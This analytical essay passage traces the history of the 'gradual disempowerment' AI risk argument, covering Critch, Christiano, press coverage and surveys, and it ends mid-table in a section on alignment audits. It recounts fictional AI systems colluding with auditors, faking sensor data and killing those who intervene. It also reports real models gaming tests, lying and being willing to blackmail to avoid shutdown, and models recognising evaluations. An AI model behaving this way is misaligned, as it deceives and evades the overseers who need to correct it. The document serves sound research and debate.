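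Critch then retold the story with the parts rearranged. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. All the versions end the same way, and Critch called what they have in common a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps.

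Critch's example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind. Critch argued that, in the same way, aligning or shutting down one AI system or company may achieve little, and reducing the competitive pressure on all of them may work better. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised on the concept, said one should look at the structure of the market, including its monopolies, regulators and unions, before considering what any particular firm might do.

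The retellings make the idea clear but are weak evidence for it. Critch chose every ending, so their agreement doesn't show how often real competition would end that way. He also accepted that such processes can protect people. Aircraft carriers and nuclear plants can have routines that keep them safe whoever is on shift, and Critch wanted AI developers to learn from organisations of this kind. Whether the production web would form depends on how strong the protective processes are compared with the harmful ones, and the 2025 paper leaves the same question open.

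### Christiano's second story

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, most of which he had written some months earlier. In the story, AI systems run factories, invest money, design drones and build further AI systems. People become unable to judge the designs themselves, so they start judging them by results. This goes wrong in small ways at first. An AI financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with the AI auditors that value its output. In a war game, drones defending a city let the enemy in as long as the reports sent from the city still look good.

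Developers respond sensibly to each failure. They penalise an AI whenever a later check uncovers fraud, install more cameras, and audit the auditors. This works for years, and people become healthier and happier in every way they can measure. They could still switch everything off, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. AI systems also begin to build and run the cameras. Watchdog systems issue warnings, but people can't tell real ones from false ones. Eventually the AI systems take over the sensors and data centres, feed themselves images of good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

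Christiano did not consider this the most likely future. In the story, alignment is harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, and he put each at about the 10th or 20th percentile of what he thought possible. Most of the story, including the comfortable phase, reads like gradual disempowerment. But Christiano insisted that every machine in it was misaligned, rather than trying to help people and failing because of how it interacted with the others. The financial adviser, for example, can predict that its client will object to the Ponzi scheme and goes ahead anyway.

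### Whether aligned AI would have prevented it

Christiano made the same diagnosis of the production web, which led to a long argument with Critch in the comments on Critch's post. Christiano asked how shareholders could end up with nothing if every company's AI is trying to benefit them. He argued that a company can automate fully, trade with other automated companies and still pay dividends, and that an aligned AI chief executive that saw disaster coming would explain the danger to the board.

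Critch replied that by then the board would have told it not to. At first the AI would meet the board regularly to check that it was still doing what they wanted. The board would find that these meetings made the company slow, and would cancel more and more of them, even after the AI warned that its decisions would fit their wishes less well. Every board would prefer that all the others kept their meetings, but they would fail to reach an agreement. (Competition law might even forbid one.)

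Christiano considered this an ordinary misaligned AI, because a system that keeps its owner happy from day to day while moving further from what the owner wants is doing exactly what alignment research is supposed to prevent. Critch thought Christiano was treating alignment as all-or-nothing, when it is a matter of degree and small shortfalls compound. He pointed out that if you multiply 1 by itself a million times you still get 1, but if you do the same with 0.9999 you get practically zero.

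Some of this is a dispute about a word, but they also disagreed about how much it costs to keep human values in a competitive economy. Christiano thought it cost very little. Suppose everyone else saves and reinvests 99% of their income and one group saves only 95%, spending the rest on living well. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the group's share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving, the loss is smaller still. The group would keep this fraction of its original share:

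$$10{,}000^{\,(0.95/0.99)\,-\,1} \approx 0.69$$

So it would lose less than a third of its share while the economy grew 10,000-fold. Shulman added that the United States, its allies and China together had roughly 40% of the world economy, and that the leading powers had been willing to regulate companies and invade small countries over much less than the threat of extinction. He argued that if their AI advisers told them honestly what was coming, there would be few enough of these powers to reach a deal, and they would be able to enforce it. He acknowledged that this could change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers.

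Critch answered with an example of two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A faction that cares only about efficient production develops within A. It makes A richer, and B copies it to keep up. Each step is too small to alarm the leaders, and by the time they are alarmed, the faction is too strong to remove. Christiano asked why people who love production for its own sake would outcompete people who also invest but have other ultimate goals. He wanted a concrete example, such as a reason American and Chinese manufacturers would cooperate with each other better than America and China do. Critch had none that satisfied him, and planned another post to clear up the confusion.

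Christiano made the stronger case about owners. Critch never fully explained how competition alone would cause people who own companies, and have AI that is loyal to them, to lose everything. But both were mostly talking about owners. When Critch mentioned that many employees already feel used by institutions that don't share their values, Christiano replied that this was an important and common complaint about the economic order, but had little to do with firms failing their shareholders. In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues made people who aren't owners central to their argument. A worker with no shares gains nothing from an AI that faithfully serves the shareholders, and can lose wages and political influence even if Christiano was right on every point.

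The two men also disagreed about what researchers should work on. Christiano wanted more of them to work on alignment. Critch expected companies to pay for much of that work anyway, since they want products that follow instructions, so he wanted new researchers to study how AI-assisted companies and countries could make and keep agreements. At the time, Critch put the chance of extinction through this kind of race at 10% or more this century, and the chance of a takeover by a single AI system or group at no more than about 3%. He had become much more worried by October 2024, when he put the chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result at 50%, in a post that Kulveit and colleagues quote.

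### Other sources of the argument

The idea of an economy without people predates the production web. In *Ascended Economy* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander described automated corporations that form self-sufficient parts of the economy. In Critch's summary, this network of companies gradually comes to disregard human values. Critch also mentioned Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), though he found its connection to AI less direct. In that essay, Alexander asks who keeps a system going if everyone in it hates it. His answer is "Moloch", an ancient god whose name he uses for situations in which each person does what competition requires and everyone ends up worse off. Several of Critch's colleagues thought of Moloch when he described the production web to them.

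Critch and Russell included the production web in a 2023 taxonomy of societal-scale AI risks. In their account, companies automate to work faster and prefer to deal with other automated companies, and humanity can't agree on when to slow down. Once the network is complete, the companies have no "production- or consumption-driven incentive" to protect people, because they no longer need them as workers or customers. This is very nearly what Kulveit and colleagues later described as the loss of implicit alignment in the economy.

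David Krueger, one of the 2025 paper's six authors, had already written a long research agenda with Critch in 2020. It treated unemployment caused by automation as a possible slippery slope towards extinction.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argued that evolution tends to favour selfish species, that future AI systems will probably be among them, and that humans may die out as a result. The 2025 paper applies evolutionary theory to ideas and customs instead, so its argument does not require AI systems to be selfish.

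The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguished decisive AI risks, in which one abrupt event ruins humanity, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock makes it collapse for good. Jedlička lists the harms in Kasirzadeh's main example, including manipulation by AI assistants, insecure computer systems, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. Jedlička treats this scenario and the 2025 paper as examples of one class, and both describe damage spreading between economic and political systems. But society becomes visibly more fragile before it breaks down in Kasirzadeh's scenario, while in the 2025 scenario it may work better than ever, with less crime and faster growth, even as people lose the ability to change its direction.

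Scholars outside AI safety supplied much of the rest. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2023 and 2024 that cultures can drift in harmful directions when the pressures that used to favour helpful customs weaken. The 2025 argument about culture is the same, except that Hanson's version gives AI little or no role. On states, Kulveit and colleagues cite MacInnes and colleagues (2024), who found that competition between states strongly affects how well they treat their people, and that a seemingly beneficial invention can make people worse off if it gives an advantage to unequal societies. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered in 2018 whether AI could make basic necessities unaffordable and leave people too weak to defend their property.

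### The claims compared

The table covers five claims that carry most of the weight in the 2025 argument.

| Claim | Earlier texts that held it | How far they went |
|---|---|---|
| People can lose control without a takeover | Alexander (2016); Christiano (2019), for a time; Critch (2021); Critch and Russell (2023); Kasirzadeh (2024) | Christiano expected a takeover soon afterwards, and his 2021 story ends with one. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a collapse. |
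| Aligning each AI with its user is not enough | Critch (2021) | Christiano disputed it. Both of his own stories assume misaligned AI. |
| Competition forces people to delegate | Christiano (2019 and 2021); Critch (2021); Critch and Russell (2023) | They stated it fully, for countries as well as companies. |
| Institutions serve people because they need them | Critch (2021) and Critch and Russell (2023), for companies | Each made the point briefly, near the end of a story. Political scientists had made it for states, without AI. |
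| Economy, culture and state weaken one another | Christiano (2019), Critch (2021) and Kasirzadeh (2024), each in part | Mostly they described companies escaping or capturing regulators, or damage spreading from one system to another. |

The first and third claims were widely known by 2021. The 2025 paper added most to the fourth. In Critch's story, companies turn harmful at the end because they can operate without people. Kulveit and colleagues argued more generally that economies, cultures and states serve people at all because they depend on them.

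Kulveit and colleagues also go well beyond the slow-failure accounts by treating culture as a system that could go wrong by itself. In Christiano's stories, AI deceives people about the state of the world. In a fast version of the production web, automated organisations run anonymous news sites that make the public feel it has won the lottery. In both cases, culture matters mainly because a misinformed public can't resist.

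For the fifth claim, the 2025 paper added a mechanism that the earlier stories lack. In Critch's stories, governments fail because they are too slow or fear losing business. The 2025 paper gives the example of a government that helps its citizens through redistribution but weakens them by doing so.

### Was it only a new name?

There is a good case that the 2025 argument had already been made. "Gradual Disempowerment" offered no new data and matched its scenario to one from 2023, and every row of the table has an entry from before 2025. The objections were old too. When Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2025 that people with loyal AI would ask it where things were heading, he was repeating what Christiano and Shulman had told Critch four years before. The co-author who answered him using groups A and B came close to repeating Critch.

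The paper's references may partly explain this. They include Christiano's 2019 post, Critch's 2024 post, *Ascended Economy*, and work by Hendrycks, Kasirzadeh, and Critch and Russell. They do not include Critch's 2021 post, Christiano's reply to it, or *Meditations on Moloch*. Readers who followed the references would have found the production web, but not the long argument about whether aligned AI would prevent it. The paper also does not answer Christiano's question about the shareholders.

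About a year after publication, a co-author listed ten ways of explaining gradual disempowerment, including Moloch, natural selection and the left-wing complaint that capitalism treats people as disposable. The co-author also noted that advertising, corporate media and money in politics might already count as examples, which makes it hard to say when the process began. The concept may have spread partly because it can be explained through so many older complaints, and many readers already believed one of them.

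The best argument that the 2025 account is more than a new name for earlier ones is that it makes a different prediction about a possible future. In that future, AI does nearly all the work, every system is honest and loyal to its owner, and the owners are a tenth of the population. The failure in Christiano's 2019 post does not occur, because it requires AI that pursues the wrong goals. Critch would worry only if competition made the owners give up supervision. On the 2025 argument, the other nine-tenths are in trouble anyway, because their government no longer needs their taxes or their work.

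The theories also imply different work. Christiano's points to better alignment methods, and Critch's to ways for competitors to reach agreements. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people also need institutions that stay accountable to citizens who have nothing to withhold from them, and few alignment researchers had been working on that.

But this extra prediction is about most people losing power to a few, which is close to power concentration. The 2025 paper relies largely on competition, as Critch did, to support the bolder claim that the owners would lose control too.

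The paper seems to be the first to join ideas from AI safety, economics, political science and the study of culture under one principle, so it is fair to call it a new synthesis. A synthesis can give readers good reason to change their minds, especially if they knew only one of the parts. But someone who had read Christiano and Critch in 2021 learned no new facts about AI from this one.

The older texts had also drawn attention. Christiano's first post has 437 points on LessWrong, whose moderators chose it for special promotion, and Critch's has 271. A survey of researchers in June 2021 referred to both. The news site Vox covered Christiano's post in 2019 and said that his first scenario involved human irrelevance but not necessarily extinction. Most of the idea had therefore been public for more than five years when the paper appeared. The paper's new ideas could explain some of the interest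 that followed, but the rest must have come from the name, the academic form, or changes in the world that made an old argument more believable.

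## Whether attention rose: counts, press coverage and surveys

If the January 2025 paper mostly restated an old worry, something else must explain the interest that followed. But it is not obvious what increased. "Attention" could mean that more people used the term, that more people believed the thesis, or that more money and staff went into the subject, and each of these can happen without the others. A newspaper can print the phrase without its readers remembering it. A researcher who has feared this outcome since 2019 may never have called it gradual disempowerment. Funders can support work on a danger they consider unlikely.

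There is good evidence that people used the term more, but the evidence on money and staff is thin, and there is almost none on belief.

### Where the term appeared

80,000 Hours published its profile of the problem in April 2025, about three months after the paper, and marked it "exploratory". In May, David Duvenaud wrote an essay for The Guardian headlined "Better at everything: how AI could make human beings irrelevant". According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, Duvenaud argued that AI companies were racing to prevent rogue takeovers while a quieter, more immediate danger was already developing. He told readers to expect hiring freezes as firms wait for next year's better AI workers.

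The conference version of the paper followed in July, and Wiblin recorded the long interview with Duvenaud on 21 August. On 17 October BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, published Chakravorty and Erwan's *Gradual disempowerment summary* (2025), a short account of the thesis. Duvenaud was a podcast guest again on 23 December, in the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)* (2025). The Economist also ran an article within about a year of the paper, according to David Krueger, one of the paper's co-authors.

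In four of these seven cases, the writer or guest was one of the paper's authors. Authors promote their work whether or not anyone is interested, so these items mainly show that editors, reviewers and podcast hosts expected an audience. BlueDot's interest may matter more, because people who take its courses learn about the idea even when it is not in the news. One participant in its course on AGI strategy wrote afterwards that the concept had stood out and had changed how they saw their own findings about workplaces.

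The wider public probably heard much less about it. Soon after the paper came out, the technology site The Decoder called gradual disempowerment a "lesser-known" existential risk in *Study warns*. On 19 October 2026, almost 21 months after the paper, CBS News published *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. Headline writers like to present their subjects as little known, so this is weak evidence about what readers knew, but the headline would not have worked if most of them had already known the term.

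The CBS reporter, Shaun Raviv, was a fellow of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that pays for news coverage of AI. More reporters with time to write about AI will produce more articles about every AI risk, including gradual disempowerment, even if nobody finds that risk more convincing.

Some of the new uses also referred to a different worry. A day after the CBS article, *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (Landymore, 2026) retold it for the technology site Futurism. The Futurism article mentioned companies that replace their workers with cheaper machines, but most of its examples were about individuals who had stopped thinking for themselves, such as students who get ChatGPT to do their homework and a hiker who was stranded on a dangerous mountain after following an AI's route.

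Krueger also noticed that many people now take gradual disempowerment to be mainly about losing skills, such as critical thinking, by deferring to AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has called this the "WALL-E problem", after the film in which machines look after helpless humans. Krueger did not see how it would necessarily lead to total disempowerment. Loss of skills plays little part in the 2025 argument, under which people who think critically could still lose their influence if nobody needed their work. A count of articles containing the phrase would therefore overstate how many people were discussing that argument.

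### Krueger's account of the paper's success

About a year after the paper came out, Krueger posted the fullest account of its reception. He called it a great success and said a friend and colleague had told him it was the most discussed paper at Google DeepMind in the previous year. He warned that this claim could reflect selection bias and should be taken with a "grain of salt".

The warning is sensible, because a friend of an author is likely to notice conversations about that author's paper, and colleagues who were arguing about some other paper had no reason to tell Krueger. Even if the anecdote is true, it shows only that staff discussed the paper a great deal. Google DeepMind's safety plan left out structural risks such as this one, so those discussions need not have changed what the company worked on.

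Krueger cared most that the term "gradual disempowerment" had, in his view, "entered the lexicon". He said people inside and outside AI safety used it to distinguish the problem from misaligned or rogue AI. He also found that people outside the field responded to it better than to stories of rogue AI. Krueger has a stake in the term's success, but his claim about vocabulary is easy to check, and the items above support it.

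One reader agreed in the comments that the framing seemed to get through to many people better, but preferred to call many of the same troubles "human safety problems". The reader thought the wording mattered because it affects the choice of remedy. Treating corruption and coordination failures as safety problems means finding out why people behave dangerously and making them safer, while treating them as disempowerment means keeping people in power. Someone can therefore accept most of the facts behind the term "disempowerment" and still object to it.

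### Whether the paper coined the term

Krueger wrote that the paper "coined the term", and Landymore repeated this in 2026. Kulveit and colleagues claimed less in their abstract, where they described themselves as "developing the concept".

The phrase "gradual human disempowerment" was in use before 2025. In May 2024 the research organisation FAR AI published *Big Picture AI Safety*, a summary of 17 interviews with AI safety experts held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked each expert how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. The most common answer was takeover by misaligned AI, which seven people accepted to some degree and two explicitly rejected. Others took what the interviewer called a more structural view, and the summary lists their worries as instability, extreme inequality, "gradual human disempowerment" and a collapse of human institutions.

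Krueger was one of the 17, so the phrase could have come from him. But it appears in the interviewer's own prose, not a quotation, and several other interviewees described something similar. Alex Turner, one of the two who rejected the takeover story, expected a complicated mix of job losses, shifts in wealth and a gradual loss of human control. Daniel Filan imagined AI systems that build their own factories and chips in an economy with little need for people. In his scenario, it would at some point stop making sense for humans to run things, and they would end up in something like a wildlife preserve.

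Nora Belrose argued that most people can now contribute something to the economy through their work, which limits how poor the average person can become. If AI is better at everything, that limit may disappear. This point later became central to the 2025 argument. Belrose put the chance of a permanent and extreme concentration of wealth and power at about 5%, and the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%.

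"Gradual Disempowerment", published in January 2025, gave the term a fixed meaning. Before then, "gradual human disempowerment" was one description among others that a writer might use. Afterwards it referred to a particular argument, with a definition and a text to cite. This change in usage makes the rise in attention harder to measure.

### Counting papers, money and staff

Counting papers that use a new term can overstate how much attention rose, because the count starts at zero even if earlier papers discussed the same danger under other names. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 papers discussed the danger in 2024 and 48 did in 2025, and that half of the 48 used the new term. A search for the term would find no papers from 2024 and 24 from 2025. But if AI safety writing also grew by 20%, the share of it that discussed the danger would not have changed.

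Nobody seems to have published yearly counts of papers on gradual disempowerment under all its names. The nearest thing is the number of links in Arb Research's annual review of technical AI safety, which rose from about 200 in 2023 to about 300 in 2024 and about 800 in 2025. The reviewers attributed the last increase to a more thorough search and to growth in the field, which they put at about 20% a year. That growth alone would have brought 300 links to only 360, so on their estimate the other 440 came mostly from the more thorough search. Almost any topic could therefore have seemed to more than double between the 2024 and 2025 reviews.

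The 2025 review covers December 2024 to November 2025, so it includes the month the paper appeared and most of the discussion that followed. It sorts research into about 70 agendas, none of which is called gradual disempowerment. The closest is "Aligning what?", which covers research that goes beyond single AI systems and asks whether institutions, economies and cultures are themselves aligned or misaligned. The reviewers listed 13 outputs under it, the same number as for tests of AI deception. They listed 22 for methods of controlling AI systems that may be hostile and 44 for sparse coding, a technique for finding interpretable concepts inside a model.

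Thirteen outputs is a respectable number for an unusual topic, but it does not show that attention rose. "Aligning what?" belongs to a section called "Multi-agent first", which was new in 2025. The reviewers warned that they redraw their categories each year, so they may have moved older work there from other categories.

The name's absence from Arb's review is also weak evidence. The reviewers focused on technical work and deliberately left out policy, strategy and what they called indirect risk, where much of the writing on gradual disempowerment would belong. They knew of the people involved, since Kulveit and his co-author Nora Ammann both commented on the review. The name was missing because the threat model had not yet become a recognised branch of technical research.

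Figures for money and staff are even sparser. 80,000 Hours named four organisations where someone might do relevant research, all of which also work on other things: Kulveit's group in Prague, Forethought, Rethink Priorities and the funder Coefficient Giving. For comparison, Arb estimated that more than 500 full-time staff were working on what it calls iterative alignment, the routine work of adjusting a model by correcting its outputs. 80,000 Hours expects policy careers to become important once people understand the threat better.

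Coefficient Giving is also the largest funder of 80,000 Hours and paid for Arb's review, so these sources on attention to the subject are not fully independent of one another. If a few people at one funder became interested, the effects could appear in several places and look like separate signs of a trend.

### Slow failure in the 2021 survey

In 2021 researchers asked 135 colleagues in AI safety and governance which kind of AI catastrophe they found most plausible, and 75 answered. Each respondent assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. One of the five was the slow catastrophe described in the first part of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*.

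The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". (Medians need not add up to 100%.) So the typical respondent considered slow failure about as likely a cause as a single superintelligent system that takes over. But respondents disagreed widely. For each scenario, at least one respondent gave it 70% or more, while 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

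These probabilities are conditional on an AI catastrophe occurring, so they are not estimates of the overall danger. A respondent who gave slow failure 12%, but thought the chance of any AI catastrophe was 10%, would have put the overall chance of slow failure at 1.2%.

The survey also defined catastrophe very broadly. The definition covered any catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently, which could include a nuclear war that a well-behaved AI would have prevented. A reader complained that this mixed the risks of too much AI with the risks of too little. The survey team accepted that their instructions should have been clearer.

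It is also uncertain which category in the 2021 survey someone with the 2025 worry about gradual disempowerment would have chosen. The survey team classed both parts of Christiano's post as scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control of the future. Anyone who feared that people would lose control of AI systems that did what their owners wanted may have had to choose "other". Most of the scenarios respondents described under "other" had no public write-up at the time. Some of the interest in gradual disempowerment could therefore have existed in 2021 but been counted under "other", the largest and least informative category.

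### What a wider group of AI researchers worried about

Most people who build or study AI do not work on safety. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of this much larger group, conducted in June and July 2024, half a year before the gradual disempowerment paper. The research team invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers, of whom 7.6% began the survey, and analysed 4,260 responses. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

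The team read the 3,718 answers and sorted each into up to three categories. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6%, compared with 7.1% for jobs and 3.4% for existential risk. About 37 people (1.0%) gave answers placed under "disempowerment", which covered the loss of human agency or meaning through automation. One of them, writing before the 2025 paper was published, feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems became more capable and more general, which is very close to the paper's thesis.

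Several related categories contain parts of the same worry: power concentration (3.9%), overuse of AI (3.3%), uncritical use (3.0%), loss of skills (2.3%) and a lack of human oversight (1.9%). With disempowerment itself, these add up to 15.4%, though the true share is probably somewhat lower because one answer can count in two categories. This total doesn't mean that 15% of AI researchers feared gradual disempowerment, since someone who dislikes seeing AI in every product may not think that humanity will lose control of its future.

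O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% figure for existential risk as a corrective to AI safety's emphasis on distant dangers. The figure reflects researchers' priorities, not how likely they think a catastrophe is. In another large survey, cited in *Big Picture AI Safety*, 2,704 machine-learning researchers gave a median chance of 5% that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, for example through human extinction. A researcher could give that answer and still name misinformation as their greatest worry, because it is already a problem.

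Answers also varied with beliefs about the future of AI. About half of the respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. If more researchers came to expect AGI, concern about all its dangers would probably rise.

### Experts on 24 risks

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks for 2025 to 2030. It used the Delphi method, in which experts typically revise their answers after seeing the group's. The risk closest to gradual disempowerment is "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers delegating key decisions to AI in ways that could leave people disempowered or mentally enfeebled. It was not among the five risks the experts considered most severe, which were dangerous capabilities, competition between AI developers or states,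 weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information.

Two of these five, competition and centralised power, also appear in the 2025 argument. The MIT list also has separate entries for inequality, the devaluation of human effort and governance failures. A respondent who accepted the whole argument would have had to spread their concern over about six of the 24 risks, so perhaps none would have stood out.

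The experts' ratings also covered only five years. Duvenaud expects a comfortable phase first, perhaps a long one, so someone could agree with him entirely and still rate the danger as low until 2030. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm above 5% for each of the 24 risks, including this one, even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce them. But their threshold for a catastrophe was a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or something like the collapse of democratic norms, which is far less severe than the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

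### The summit survey of February 2026

The best evidence since the paper comes from a survey of attendees at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of leaders in work on existential risk. Before the summit, the organisers asked attendees whether various problems should receive more or fewer resources, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). They published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them.

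AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, had the highest average, +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more work on it. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14, almost entirely because of respondents who expected AGI later. If individual answers typically varied by about one point, the sampling error for a group of 59 would be about 0.13. The respondents therefore clearly wanted more work on human takeover, but −0.14 is too close to zero to be confident that they wanted less on misaligned AI.

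The published results have no category for gradual disempowerment. Someone who wanted more work on it could only have shown this indirectly, perhaps by supporting work on human takeover or on "better futures", which scored +0.51. The organisers also reported that attendees widely agreed in their memos that risks from aligned AI deserved far more attention. These risks included power concentration, authoritarian entrenchment and lock-in (an arrangement that nobody can later undo). The summit is therefore good evidence of interest in the risk most closely related to gradual disempowerment, that a few people end up with power.

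Disempowerment did come up in another question, about the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" before 2100, where the median answer was 25%. That figure combines sudden takeover, slow loss of influence and extinction, and respondents disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even without present-day humans. Another wondered how far most people control their own time today, which resembles Tyler Cowen's objection to the 2025 paper.

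Kulveit objected to the survey in a comment. He thought the organisers had invited people partly because they shared the views of one cluster within AI safety, which he guessed did about 30% of the thinking on the subject. Prominent members of that cluster had then recommended work on AI-enabled human takeover in widely read memos, which the organisers had put on the reading list. He argued that if a poll of the same people then found strong support for such work, it should not be reported as agreement among the field's leaders.

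He also found the question ambiguous. Some respondents might have imagined a growing budget and voted for everything, while others might have assumed a fixed budget and given something a negative score to balance their positive ones. In the second case, the −0.14 for misaligned takeover would result partly from that balancing.

One of the organisers accepted that the attendees were a selected group but thought the reading list had less influence than Kulveit suggested. After a short initial period, the organisers had ranked memos by attendees' votes, and the memos on risks from aligned AI did well. Many people had probably also answered before reading any memos.

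This answers the complaint about the memos better than the one about the invitations. Another commenter named five groups outside the cluster that had their own views on existential risk. One group studied interactions among many AI systems and institutions, and the commenter counted Kulveit as a member. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented at the summit. If Kulveit's group was among those missing, the summit may have understated interest in gradual disempowerment even while it overstated agreement on power grabs.

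### Why the surveys cannot show a change of mind

| Survey | When people answered | What they had to do | Where gradual disempowerment would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and governance researchers | 2021 | Divide probability among scenarios, assuming an AI catastrophe | In the slow scenario or under "other" |
| *Big Picture AI Safety* | March 2023 to February 2024 | Describe the most likely route to catastrophe | Wherever the interviewee raised it |
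| O'Donovan and colleagues | June and July 2024 | Name their greatest worry | Under "disempowerment" and its neighbours |
| MIT | Forecasts for 2025 to 2030 | Judge the severity of 24 risks | Spread over about six risks |
| Summit attendees | February 2026 | Say which problems need more resources | No category of its own |

Comparing the 2021 and 2026 surveys does not show that researchers had moved away from misaligned takeover, because both the questions and the respondents were different. Respondents in 2021 estimated probabilities, while those in 2026 gave opinions about budgets. Someone who thought misaligned takeover by far the most likely catastrophe in both years could still have said in 2026 that it already had enough staff. The average can also move without anyone changing their mind if a summit's organisers invite more policy specialists.

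Comparing the summit with the 2024 survey would be worse. The median respondent at the summit put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 25%, while 3.4% of survey respondents named existential risk as their main worry. Different people were answering different questions, so almost none of the gap could be the effect of a paper that came out in between.

A repeat of the 2024 survey would be a much better test. If it used the same invitation method and open question and received a similar number of answers, a rise in the "disempowerment" category from 1.0% to about 1.6% would be too large to attribute to chance. The same people, or at least people following the same rules, would have to sort both sets of answers, because a team that had read the 2025 paper might count some answers as disempowerment that an earlier team would have put under jobs.

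Individuals sometimes report a change in their own thinking. A commenter on Krueger's post had concluded that the race between AI developers would be fast in any case, and so no longer judged AI policies by whether they slowed it. The commenter now judged them by whether they spread or concentrated power. This is only one person, and the new concern was as much about power concentration as about gradual disempowerment.

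Only the 2021 survey recorded how a whole group said their views had changed. Of its respondents, 69% said they gave the superintelligence scenario a lower probability than they had in their first year in the field. Some may have misremembered their earlier views, and the survey team noted that others might have lowered their estimates only because they had come to expect another catastrophe first. Still, if most of these researchers had already become less convinced by the best-known takeover story by 2021, events in 2025 cannot be the whole reason people were looking for alternatives.

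## Alignment tests and the belief that current models are broadly aligned

In 2021, AI systems were too weak for anyone to learn much by testing whether they would blackmail the people in charge of them. By 2025 companies were running such tests, and during the year the results went from alarming to fairly good. If this made a takeover by misaligned AI look less likely, gradual disempowerment would have become a larger part of people's remaining worry about AI, even if they had learned nothing new about gradual disempowerment itself.

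### How one model audits another

In automated auditing, a researcher describes a scenario to an auditor model, which then tries to get the model under test to misbehave. A judge model grades the transcript. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, gives the examples of an assistant for shopping on the dark web and an imminent shutdown that the model can avoid only by harming people.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a purchasing assistant would hide an expensive mistake. The auditor might play the manager, make up emails from a supplier, arrange for the assistant to order ten times as much steel as needed, and then ask for the weekly report. If the report leaves out the mistake, the auditor can ask directly whether anything went wrong. The judge grades the whole exchange. A company can run many such scenarios on an old model and a new one and compare the grades.

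Jan Leike, who leads the alignment science team at Anthropic, calls this audit the best measure available, though a very imperfect one. It can catch only misbehaviour that the auditor provokes and the judge recognises. Anthropic also uses the results to decide what to fix, so any improvement may come partly from fixing the problems the audit happens to detect.

### From alarm to optimism

Companies had begun to rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. Some alignment researchers had long feared that this would produce agents that pursue their own goals and deceive people to protect those goals. The first models trained heavily this way were discouraging. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tasks by gaming the tests, OpenAI's o1 deceived at high rates in evaluations,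 and o3 lied a lot. Most models of this period were willing to blackmail people to avoid a shutdown. Leike was nervous enough in 2025 to write an internal memo, which he later said did not age well.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September 2025, did much better on the audits than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, released on 22 May. Opus 4.5, released on 24 November, did better still. Leike reports that OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5. To reduce blackmail and similar behaviour by agents, Anthropic made simple changes to training, adding some examples for the model to imitate, some new reinforcement learning tasks, and synthetic data for training the model that assigns rewards. The measured rate of such behaviour was essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 on.

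A model might recognise an alignment test and behave well only until it is over. Leike responded to this worry that Anthropic had found a set of training data that was making Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests, and removed it. If this awareness had been hiding bad behaviour, a less aware model should have misbehaved more, but the final model was less aware and less misaligned. This is decent evidence that the good scores were not mainly due to test awareness, but it concerns only one model, and its developer made the measurements. Leike said he could not speak for other companies' models.

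Leike thought there was still work to do, and called the present situation alignment "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Once they can't, improving a model's alignment would be like raising its score on a test that nobody can see or fully trust. Anthropic had spent much of 2025 studying how to oversee hard tasks with no clear right answer, and had made little progress. Leike planned to build a model as good as people at alignment research, check its work while people could still understand it, and let it tackle the harder problem. A reader objected that if one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research, they would tend to make the same mistakes and nobody independent would catch them.

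Evan Hubinger, who led the team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models are "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose, he would probably pick what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what a median human would want. But he was still very worried about later models, and he revisited three problems whose chances of proving catastrophic he had estimated in early 2024.

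| How a model could become misaligned | Estimate in early 2024 | View in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
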